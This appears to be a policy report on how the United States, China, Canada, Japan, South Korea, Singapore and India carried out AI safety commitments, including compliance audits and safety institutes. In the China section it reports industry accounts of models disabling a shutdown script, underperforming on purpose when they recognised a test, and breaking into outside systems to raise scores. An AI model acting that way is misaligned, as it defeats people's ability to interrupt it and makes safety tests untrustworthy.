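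The five that had were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The health department identified 11 statutes that allowed it to regulate AI, directly or indirectly, and described four regulatory actions it planned to take. It could give these answers because it had already done much of the thinking for its AI strategy and for the Food and Drug Administration's action plan on medical devices that use AI.

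The Department of Transportation's plan was among the missing ones. This is a serious gap for safety because the department's agencies regulate civil aviation and set safety standards for cars. Without a plan, the public could not use this procedure to learn which powers the department thought it had over self-driving cars, or where those powers fell short.

The second order required most civilian agencies to publish an annual list of their own AI uses. These inventories had some potential as a safety check, because agencies had to identify any use that conflicted with the nine principles and plan how to fix it. The first ones were due by March 2022. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might cover, 168 had no published inventory in late 2022. Many of those may have had no AI to list, but of the 49 agencies that an earlier government-commissioned study had found using or testing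 AI, 23 (47 percent) had no published inventory.

Published inventories were incomplete too. Customs and Border Protection has published six privacy assessments and a website about the facial recognition system it uses to check travellers, but the agency's parent department left the system out of its inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, although another office had publicized more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

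### Does unverified mean undone?

The audit may understate compliance, because agencies could have done much more than they published. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge this. The implemented share would be 84 percent if agencies had carried out all 26 of the unconfirmed requirements, and 27 percent if they had carried out none. That range is far too wide to support a general claim that the government ignored its own orders, so the 26 requirements belong under "unverifiable" rather than "dropped".

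The objection is much weaker where the order required agencies to publish something. An agency that wrote a plan but never published it did not meet that requirement. The finding that 36 of 41 agencies had published no plan is more reliable than the overall figure of 27 percent, provided the researchers' list of agencies was about right. The researchers may have missed a few published plans, but a plan that a determined research team cannot find is of little use to the public.

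Later events partly support both sides. After the results came out in December 2022, eight agencies, including the Departments of Transportation, the Treasury and Education, published an inventory or an explanation. They were evidently able to comply, so their earlier silence was poor evidence that they had no information to give, but they had still not complied when the researchers checked.

Critics could also fairly object that the audit gives every line equal weight, so a notice asking for comments counts as much as government-wide guidance on AI. The researchers reply that major requirements were among those not met, and they published their line-by-line results so that others can apply different weights. They concede that agencies may miss deadlines just as often in other fields, for which few comparable studies exist. The audit therefore shows that implementation was poor, but not that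 agencies treated AI worse than other subjects.

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the agencies' compliance failures mainly to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions about who had to comply and what counted as AI. They also consider that agencies may have put little effort into policies they expected a new president to drop. Each of these explanations fits the failures of 2021 and 2022. The next administration's orders partly tested them, because its leaders paid far more attention to compliance.

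### What changed under Biden

Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counted 150 requirements in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, more than three times as many as in the three earlier texts together. The White House published the deadlines with its 90-day count of completed tasks, and NIST set up a web page to track its own tasks. Stanford HAI called this a significant improvement on how earlier administrations had handled their AI orders.

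Agencies also did much better at publishing plans. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) covers the records of 266 agencies up to October 2024. It reports that 86 percent of the main departments and large independent agencies had published either a plan for complying with OMB's March 2024 guidance or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with the 12 percent of agencies that had published plans under Trump's 2019 order.

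The two percentages cover different groups of agencies. The 86 percent is based on 35 agencies, all either large or subject to special rules on financial management. The 12 percent is based on the earlier list of 41, which included 19 independent regulators, none of which had published a plan. Without them, the earlier figure rises to five of 22, or 23 percent. The improvement is therefore smaller than it first appears, but still large.

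The plans also covered different subjects: in 2021 agencies had to explain how they might regulate other people's AI, and in 2024 how they would govern their own. The second task is easier in some ways, since an agency needs no new power over companies to set up an internal committee. The higher figure shows that agencies had become better at answering the White House, but it is not evidence that they had become better at regulating AI.

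Timing also improved. Nineteen of the 24 main agencies published their plans by the deadline, and the other five followed within weeks. Of the 11 other large agencies, three published on time and three more within weeks. The deadline drew more public attention than any similar one agencies had faced in 2021 or 2022. Biden's order and the OMB guidance also required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and by October 2024, 94 percent of the 35 agencies had publicly named theirs.

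Money explains less of the improvement. About 65 percent of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budget proposals, although the researchers note that an uncertain budget may have discouraged them. Excluding the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million, the agencies that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's work. Of the named chief AI officers, 89 percent already had another senior job, such as chief information officer. Pressure from the top and a clearer list of who had to comply therefore seem to have been enough to get documents written, even without much new money. That counts against the view that a lack of resources was the main reason for the missing plans of 2021.

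The contents of the plans are less encouraging. The researchers examined 42 of them:

| What the plan included | Agencies | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal body to govern AI | 37 | 88% |
| Barriers to responsible use | 28 | 67% |
| Development of internal guidance on generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| Details of how those safeguards work | 9 | 21% |

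Agencies were much more likely to report a new committee than to describe a safeguard. They may have left some safeguards out of their public plans, but most of the plans did not explain what would stop a harmful system from being used. The barriers agencies named most often were a lack of resources, skilled staff and technical infrastructure, so money and expertise may matter more for carrying out a plan than for writing one. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, quoted the researchers' view that governance was still "hindered by limited transparency, resource constraints, and inconsistencies in meeting mandates".

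Stanford HAI published this assessment on 17 January 2025. Three days later, on returning to office, Trump revoked Biden's order. The law firm Linklaters noted that the order had included testing and reporting requirements for AI developers. The revocation ended those requirements, so this report classes them as openly dropped. Stanford HAI had last updated the status of the 150 requirements in June 2024 and stopped tracking them after the revocation, so there is no final count of the requirements that agencies had met.

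The duty to write compliance plans outlasted the order. According to FedScoop's *AI Compliance Plans*, agencies have released new plans under Trump that cite many of the same barriers and vary widely in how they treat high-impact uses of AI. The inventories have a firmer basis than the plans because Congress wrote them into the defence authorisation act for 2023. Both commitments count as institutionalized. They oblige agencies to disclose and plan their own use of AI but put no duty on the companies that develop it.

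### The deadlines of 2026

Agencies began to miss deadlines again in 2026, this time for measures against state AI laws. Trump had ordered these measures in December 2025, and his administration wanted to replace the state laws with a single federal standard. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (2026) reported that agencies had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to evaluate the state laws, and that the administration might use lawsuits and funding cuts against them.

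More than a month after that date, agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced three of the steps due on it, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). One was guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, on how its law applies to AI models and when it might override state laws. Like OMB in 2019, the commission had a single document to write by a fixed date and was late. The Stanford researchers had also struggled to distinguish steps that were not completed from steps that were completed but not publicly announced.

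The order targeted state regulation, and states were writing many of the new rules to protect their residents from harm by AI. These missed deadlines are therefore not failures on safety, and a delay in federal action against such rules may leave people better protected for a while. Counting missed deadlines on AI, whether in 2019 or 2026, is of little use in assessing safety unless the count also records what each deadline was for.

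Trump's June 2026 order on access to advanced models gave agencies new deadlines of 30 to 60 days to improve their cyber defences, but it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, as Axios reported in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

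## China, 2017 to 2026: a plan with a 2025 target for safety assessment

In 2017, China's State Council committed the government to being able to assess and control AI systems by 2025. This went further than Trump's order two years later, which required American agencies to write plans. China has since built a strict system for checking the text and images that AI services produce. It began to address how AI systems behave much later, and has so far relied mainly on voluntary tests and non-binding guidance to do so.

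### The plan's safety provisions and dates

Most of the plan's safety measures are in one paragraph on supervising and evaluating AI. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council called for an early-warning mechanism, systematic test methods and indicators, and a test platform covering many fields to support the certification of AI products. Evaluators were to consider a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability as well as its economic effects. The State Council also wanted regulation at two levels, with designers accountable for how they build a system and officials supervising how people use it. Regulating design as well as use could help officials find design faults before they hurt anyone.

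Another passage, on law and ethics, called for research on civil and criminal liability and for a way to trace who was responsible for a failure. It called for faster work on safety laws for self-driving cars and service robots in particular. It also said China would help study international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision".

The State Council set targets for three years:

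| By | Rules and ethics | Assessment of AI systems | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | No target | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies | "AI security assessment and control capabilities" | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies | No target | Over 1 trillion yuan |

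Only the industry targets have figures, which makes the 2025 goal for assessment much harder to check.

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a "Santa's list" and suspected that officials had included some phrases only to placate rival departments. He still expected them to spend considerable resources carrying it out. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the attention to regulation and ethics was unusually foresighted. They saw the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, as the force behind the plan, and the ministry was to house the office that would implement it. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, went on to write many of the binding rules. Its main business is online information, which probably helps explain why content came first.

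### What depends on "safety" or "security"

DigiChina's translators used "security" for 安全 throughout the paragraph on supervision. The programmer Wei Dai thought this was a mistake and posted his own translation in a comment on fortyeridania's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), a forum post linking to the translators' analysis. He chose the word by context and kept "national security" and "cybersecurity" but used "safety" for most of the general measures.

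| DigiChina | Wei Dai |
|---|---|
| "AI security supervision and evaluation system" | "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" |
| "early warning mechanism of AI security monitoring" | "AI safety monitoring and early warning mechanism" |
| "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| "AI security certification" | "AI safety certification" |

The choice of reading affects what would count as meeting the 2025 target. Under the "security" reading, the government could meet it by testing models for vulnerability to hackers and for forbidden content, and still be unable to tell whether a model would ignore an order to stop.

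The context mostly supports Wei Dai. The paragraph opens with national security and state secrets, where "security" is plainly right. But the sentence about keeping AI "controllable" deals with jobs and social ethics, and the tests were to cover uncertainty and interpretability. None of these has much to do with attackers.

Chinese officials still use the word very broadly. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, applies it to models that deceive their testers, leaks of personal data and other countries' export controls. The newsletter ChinAI translates the word as "safety/security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which is clumsy but probably the most accurate solution.

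The plan's promise to study "robot alienation" can't be verified, because nobody can establish what the phrase meant. The Chinese term, 异化, combines a character meaning "different" or "abnormal" with one meaning "transform", and usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. Wei Dai found few other texts that applied it to robots. He guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien values. If he was right, loss of control was on the State Council's agenda in 2017. Another commenter passed on a friend's theory that it meant the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots. The plan mentions the phrase alongside safety supervision, which slightly favours Wei Dai's guess.

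### The industry ministry's targets for 2020

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turned some of these aims into tasks with a deadline in a three-year action plan, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018). The ministry wanted a system of industry standards and a third-party platform for pilot testing by 2020. It also planned to evaluate the reliability and safety of important products and to set up a security platform for monitoring threats, testing systems, sharing information and responding to emergencies.

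The ministry set much more exact targets for product performance. Face recognition was to be correct more than 90 percent of the time in complex, moving scenes, and the best medical imaging systems were to have a false negative rate below 1 percent. The medical target also concerns safety, since a missed disease can kill a patient. But the ministry gave no figure for how many products it would test or how reliable most of them had to be.

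The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), now runs the best-known public tests. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark, a standard set of tests, in April 2024. That was more than three years after the deadline for a testing platform. The ministry may have sponsored earlier tests that attracted less notice.

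Its promise on standards has fared better. China's market regulator announced that the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 49 are for particular industries and 29 are general, covering subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness. Work on standards is clearly institutionalized, but the total does not show how much of it concerns safety.

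### Ethics norms and the control of content

China met its 2020 target for initial norms and rules, though only in outline. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI. From January 2020, rules on online audio and video required labels on fabricated recordings made with deep learning. In September 2021 the committee went further on control with ethical norms under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time. The norms included no instructions for developers on how to make this possible and no penalties.

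The CAC and other agencies then wrote binding rules. Their provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on synthetic media in January 2023. Both were still in force in February 2026, according to Duan (2026) in *China AI Note*. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023.

Under these rules, a company must file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. If such a service uses generative AI, the company must also carry out a security assessment. In February 2024, TC260 set out how to do the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement against the state, discrimination, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers. It tests the model on a sample of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. It also checks that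 the model refuses questions it should not answer.

In 2016, American planners called for assurance before AI systems came into widespread use. The Chinese government later made one form of assurance compulsory, but it mainly covers content, so a model could pass every check and still delete a user's files while carrying out a task. Tests of finished models suggest that developers comply. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state centric AI governance weakens protection of rights* cites findings that leading Chinese models refuse questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang or Taiwan, evade them, or repeat the state's position.

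Some newer rules protect people from other kinds of harm. China has put facial recognition under a mandatory filing regime, according to the legal publisher Chambers. In April 2026 the CAC proposed rules on virtual avatars that would protect people's likenesses and require clear labels, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports. A rule on AI companions from the same month bars them from acting as romantic partners for minors, the subject of Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

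### Frameworks and tests for AI behaviour

Loss of control over AI first appeared explicitly in Chinese official guidance in September 2024, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*. The committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. It also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

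The remedies were often much less substantial than the warnings. In the second version, for example, TC260 warned that open-source models would help criminals train malicious ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the technical response unsatisfying because it was only a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

By the third version, dated September 2026, TC260 was describing some of this behaviour as reported fact. It cited industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concluded that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests. The threat to tests matters to regulators who rely on them, because a model that recognises a test could pass it and behave differently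 afterwards.

None of the three frameworks is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first a "toolbox". In Chen's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television item, law professor Wen Yuheng said that regulators could judge companies against the third. Companies therefore have good reason to follow it, although breaching it is not in itself illegal.

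The CAC and other agencies came closer to regulating behaviour in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Much of the technical detail is still missing. TC260 has proposed eight new standards for agents, six of them as priorities for the next year or two.

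CAICT's benchmark originally covered content, resistance to attack and safety in use. Version 2.0, from February 2026, gives much more attention to the dangers of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, which suggests that it depends on their cooperation. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the authorities had started building their own safety benchmark, which would cover risks including data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The government probably did not have a mature way to assess models by its 2025 target date, since it was only starting this benchmark half a year later.

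Concordia AI, a private organisation, has meanwhile taken the lead on part of the monitoring that the State Council planned in 2017. Its platform tracks models from 15 developers in China and abroad for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Its results for early 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control, according to the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

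China has also created safety bodies that deal mostly with other countries. Policy experts with international contacts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association after the first American and British AI safety institutes were founded. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a way to take part in global discussions of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) while fitting into domestic politics. China had by then signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit. In November 2026 its legislature ratified the agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Neither body gives the CAC more capacity to test a model before release.

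### The comprehensive AI law

The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and again in 2024. The legislature's 2025 work plan listed an AI law only for preliminary review, according to BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. The committees that handle delegates' bills had nothing significant to add in their year-end reports, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

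Officials promised faster work on AI legislation through much of 2026. In March the legislature pledged to step up its research on an AI law, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May the State Council put faster work on comprehensive legislation on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). A spokesman for the state planning commission promised in July to speed up the law, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another official of the commission repeated the promise and added safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

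Officials could have put basic duties into law, such as testing a system and being able to stop it, and left the changing details to standards. That would have addressed a reasonable argument for waiting, which is that a statute from 2023 would have barely covered agents, while TC260 has been able to revise its framework every year. Wen sees these revisions as governing in small, quick steps. TC260's guiding principles may also explain the delay, since they make innovation the first priority.

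One general law, the Cybersecurity Law, now mentions AI. The legislature amended it in October 2025 to add an article on AI, and the amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, as Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* reports. The article commits the state to improving ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article belongs to a chapter on state support for cybersecurity. It therefore gives the 2017 promise a basis in law but adds no specific duty for developers.

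The promised safety law for self-driving cars is further along than the general AI law. In August 2026 legislators reviewed a draft road traffic law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua did not list the draft among the laws adopted at the November session.

### Whether China met the 2025 target

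The main provisions of 2017 have had very different fates:

| Provision | What exists in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of design and use | Algorithm filing and security assessment for public services | Institutionalized, mainly for content |
| Test methods and benchmarks | CAICT benchmark, with a further state benchmark begun in 2026 | Institutionalized, but dependent on companies' cooperation |
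| Certification | Third-party assessments that developers may commission | Optional |
| Early-warning mechanism | A renewed call for one in Framework 3.0 | Still a goal |
| Safety law for self-driving cars | A chapter in the draft road traffic law | Not yet adopted |

On a generous reading, China met the target. The State Council asked only for an "initial" system of laws and for some capability to assess safety. By the end of 2025, China had binding rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, a compulsory assessment for many services offered to the public, and a benchmark that CAICT regularly updated. In Chinese official usage, 安全 ("safety" or "security") includes the control of information, so the government may have built the system it intended.

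Supporters of this reading can also argue that controlling the content models produce makes it easier to control their behaviour later. The CAC already has files on companies and the power to demand an assessment, and could add tests for deception or unauthorised action. No American agency had that combination of powers under the orders of 2019 and 2020. But the 2023 measures cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a company that tests or uses a dangerous model only internally. This gap is serious because a model can break out of its test environment before it is released.

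The stricter reading is based on the word "controllable" and the tests for risk, uncertainty and interpretability that the plan describes. By that standard, the government had frameworks and a new benchmark by the end of 2025, but no compulsory test of whether an advanced model obeys its operators. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the main Chinese AI conference, found that regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and content, and much less with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Responsibility is also spread across many bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese bodies with a role, including the CAC, three security and military organisations and the industry and science ministries.

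The Asia Society's account may understate how fast priorities are changing. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 adopted nearly the same words in September. Security agencies may also test models in secret. But Xi's statement does not itself establish any testing, and secret tests would not provide the open supervision system that the State Council promised.

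On this evidence, China met its 2025 target for content but not for the behaviour of AI systems. For content, it has binding rules for companies and a procedure for checking their services. The agent guidelines and the new benchmark, both from 2026, are early steps towards assessing behaviour. The State Council's goals for 2030 mention laws, ethics and policy but not assessment, so the 2017 plan sets no new deadline for assessing behaviour.

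## Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, 2017 to 2026

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India all had a first AI strategy or national programme by mid-2018. None of these early texts assigned a public body to test whether AI systems were safe. By early 2025 all five governments had opened or announced an AI safety institute, and Japan and South Korea soon had general AI laws.

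### Canada

Canada's C$125 million strategy dates from the March 2017 federal budget, according to the Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Its closest thing to a safety measure was the AI & Society programme. CIFAR's 2018 web page, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, describes the programme as funding working groups to study AI's effects on the economy, government and society and publish their findings. Alison McDermott, an official at the innovation department, told a parliamentary committee that some of CIFAR's money would support research on ethics, law and public policy (transcript on openparliament.ca). Both descriptions concern AI's effects on society rather than the reliability of the systems themselves. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, sat on the strategy's international advisory committee, so CIFAR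 had access to expert advice on that subject.

AI & Society received very little of the money. An evaluation by Canada's innovation department, ISED (2022), found that 93 percent of the strategy's funding went to three research institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. CIFAR kept the other 7 percent to cover administration, coordination and AI & Society. If that share held for the whole C$125 million, the programme got less than C$8.75 million over five years. It held workshops with French and British research funders and another on the risks of AI to children, according to CIFAR's *AI and Society*. CIFAR still runs the programme and publishes its reports, so the 2017 commitment counts as funded and institutionalized. The commitment was easy to keep because it required only meetings and publications.

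The strategy's second phase began in 2021 with C$443.8 million, and the government added C$174 million in 2024, according to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The phase covered commercialization, standards, and talent and research. The Standards Council of Canada received C$8.6 million, about 2 percent of the 2021 sum, partly for a programme to assess whether AI systems conform to standards. The standards work was the part of the second phase most relevant to safety, but ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) excluded it because the council is a state-owned corporation. The evaluation therefore covered training courses and delays in buying computers, but not whether anyone had assessed an AI system.

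In June 2022 the Canadian government also introduced legislation, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm, and a minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious and imminent danger. The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa criticises the lack of public consultation on the act, which made the act harder to defend.

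The present government has not revived the act. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, reports that the government has no plans for AI-specific regulation and that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, thinks his predecessors "over-indexed" on it. The act therefore counts as dropped. McLauchlan (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, reports that Solomon has proposed a Digital Safety Commission that could fine companies up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue. It would mainly deal with privacy and social media, and as of September 2026 the bill to create it had not become law.

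The Canadian AI Safety Institute has outlasted the bill. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It is an office within the innovation department. CIFAR distributes the institute's grants to outside researchers, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The Logic reported that, at the launch, officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to test models before release.

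The institute has since supported a fair amount of research for its budget. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists ten research grants, two longer collaborative projects and 13 projects at the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents. The institute's mandate now covers systems that may "hinder human oversight", according to ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, which brings it much closer to the problem of control than AI & Society ever was. But it has no regulatory authority, as Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* notes. No statute establishes it either, so a minister could close it without a vote in parliament.

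In June 2026 the government published a new strategy, AI for All. It promises another C$50 million to expand the institute, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and renewed funding for the standards council, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the strategy's total spending at more than C$2 billion, so the institute's share is at most 2.5 percent. The government set a target of raising businesses' use of AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, but set no date for the certification scheme. Researchers found the same imbalance between growth and protection in the strategies of 2016 to 2019.

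Solomon's international proposals go further than his domestic ones. In September 2026, he and other G7 ministers discussed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). No Canadian law requires developers to submit models for such an evaluation.

### Japan

Japan's strategy of March 2017 was a plan for bringing AI into industry, especially health care and transport. Kung found no ethics measures in it and no funding figure. The government partly addressed the lack of ethics measures in March 2019, when a council of ministers adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. One of the seven principles, on security, calls for research on assessing risks and warns society against depending on a single AI system or a small number of them. A second national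 strategy, issued in June 2019, was based on the principles.

The principles were not binding and had no dedicated budget, but officials kept working on them. In July 2021 an expert group at the economy ministry published guidelines for applying them. *G20.AI* (Vats and Natarajan, 2022), a comparison of the G20 countries' strategies, lists these guidelines and the 2019 strategy as Japan's national approach. In April 2024 the economy and communications ministries merged the 2021 guidelines with two older sets into a single voluntary document for business.

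Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It does not license or approve models.

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed the country's first general law on AI, which took full effect that September. The law created an AI headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to adopt a basic plan, which it did in December 2025. Officials can investigate violations of people's rights by AI and give companies guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalties for refusing. The law makes AI policy a permanent part of government, but it gives no one the power to keep an unsafe system off the market.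 Supporters can point out that existing laws on medical devices, cars and personal data still apply, and that Japanese companies often follow voluntary official guidance. Foreign developers, which make most of the most capable models, may not follow it.

### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry published a research strategy in May 2018 with a budget of 2.2 trillion won (about US$2 billion) over five years. It included plans for graduate schools, AI chips and large projects in defence, medicine and public safety. "Public safety" here meant using AI to protect people from dangers such as crime and disasters, not protecting them from AI.

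The broader National Strategy for AI of December 2019 included social aims, which Ethos' *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025) summarises as improving people's happiness and quality of life and responding to changes in the job market. The government also promised ethical standards and measures against harmful side effects. It published the standards a year later. They were voluntary and listed safety as one of ten requirements. The ministry's research funding included no separate sum for safety.

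The AI Basic Act is much stronger. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Two of its provisions deal most directly with safety:

| Systems covered | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| "High-impact" systems, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loans | Run a risk management plan, explain results where technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
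| Systems trained with very large amounts of computing power | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry |

A government decree sets the threshold for the second group at 10^26 operations used in training and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky a system is. The threshold appeals to regulators because it is easy to check if a developer is honest about its training. But it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold would escape this duty.

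Enforcement is weak for now. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), a trivial sum for a large developer. The ministry can impose it only for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, or disobeying one of the ministry's orders. A developer that never assesses its model's risks therefore can't be fined unless it also disobeys an order to do so. Before the act took effect, the ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year, which rules them out until late January 2027, and that it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. An order to stop is a more serious threat than a fine because losing access to the Korean market would cost a developer far more.

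The act also provides a legal basis for South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 at a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. That basis is firmer than the Canadian arrangement, but the law allows, rather than requires, the science minister to operate the institute.

### Singapore

Singapore's first national programme, AI Singapore, began in May 2017 with up to S$150 million over five years from the National Research Foundation. It paid for research, training and help for companies, with no separate sum for safety. The government's main early document on safety was the Model AI Governance Framework, which the data protection and media regulators published in January 2019, ten months before the national strategy.

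The framework is more practical than most documents of its time because it turns the principle of human oversight into a procedure. A company first estimates how likely its system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. It then chooses whether people should approve every decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let it act alone. A shop can let a system recommend products on its own, while a hospital should have a doctor decide. However, a company could ignore the framework or underestimate the risk without penalty.

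Singapore's officials then built the tools that most other early strategies lacked. In May 2022 they launched AI Verify, a set of software tests and checklists that companies can use to examine their own systems. The software tested fairness, explainability and robustness, and the checklists covered matters that software cannot measure, such as who is responsible for a system. The first version worked only on conventional models that sort or predict, so in 2024 a foundation set up by the regulator released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models. AI Verify does not certify that a system is safe, and the system's developer usually decides whether to run the tests and publish the results.

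In May 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. It had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. Canada's innovation department, ISED, lists Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders of a joint project to test models in several languages, with Canada contributing tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. These tests matter because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

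### India

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence as a discussion paper in June 2018. The paper proposed an ethics council at each of the new AI research centres and guidelines on privacy, security and ethics for each sector, as Kung records. It included no funding figure. NITI Aayog can advise ministries but cannot order them to act, so its proposals were not commitments.

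The ethics councils depended on research centres that did not yet exist. By 2021 NITI Aayog was instead proposing a single national body to advise on responsible AI. It cannot be verified whether any research centre set up the kind of council described in 2018. In 2023 the Indian Council of Medical Research published ethical guidelines for AI in health care, and the telecommunications department's engineering centre issued a voluntary standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems. Because the standard covers only fairness, an unreliable system could still get a good rating.

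In March 2024, India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about US$1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" section received about 205 million rupees, or 0.2 percent of the total. In January 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute under this section, with the work spread across universities and other partners. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 give the institute a role in testing and research, but rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Safety has a smaller share of the budget than in Canada's 2026 strategy, and the institute will need a lot of help from its partners to test the most capable models.

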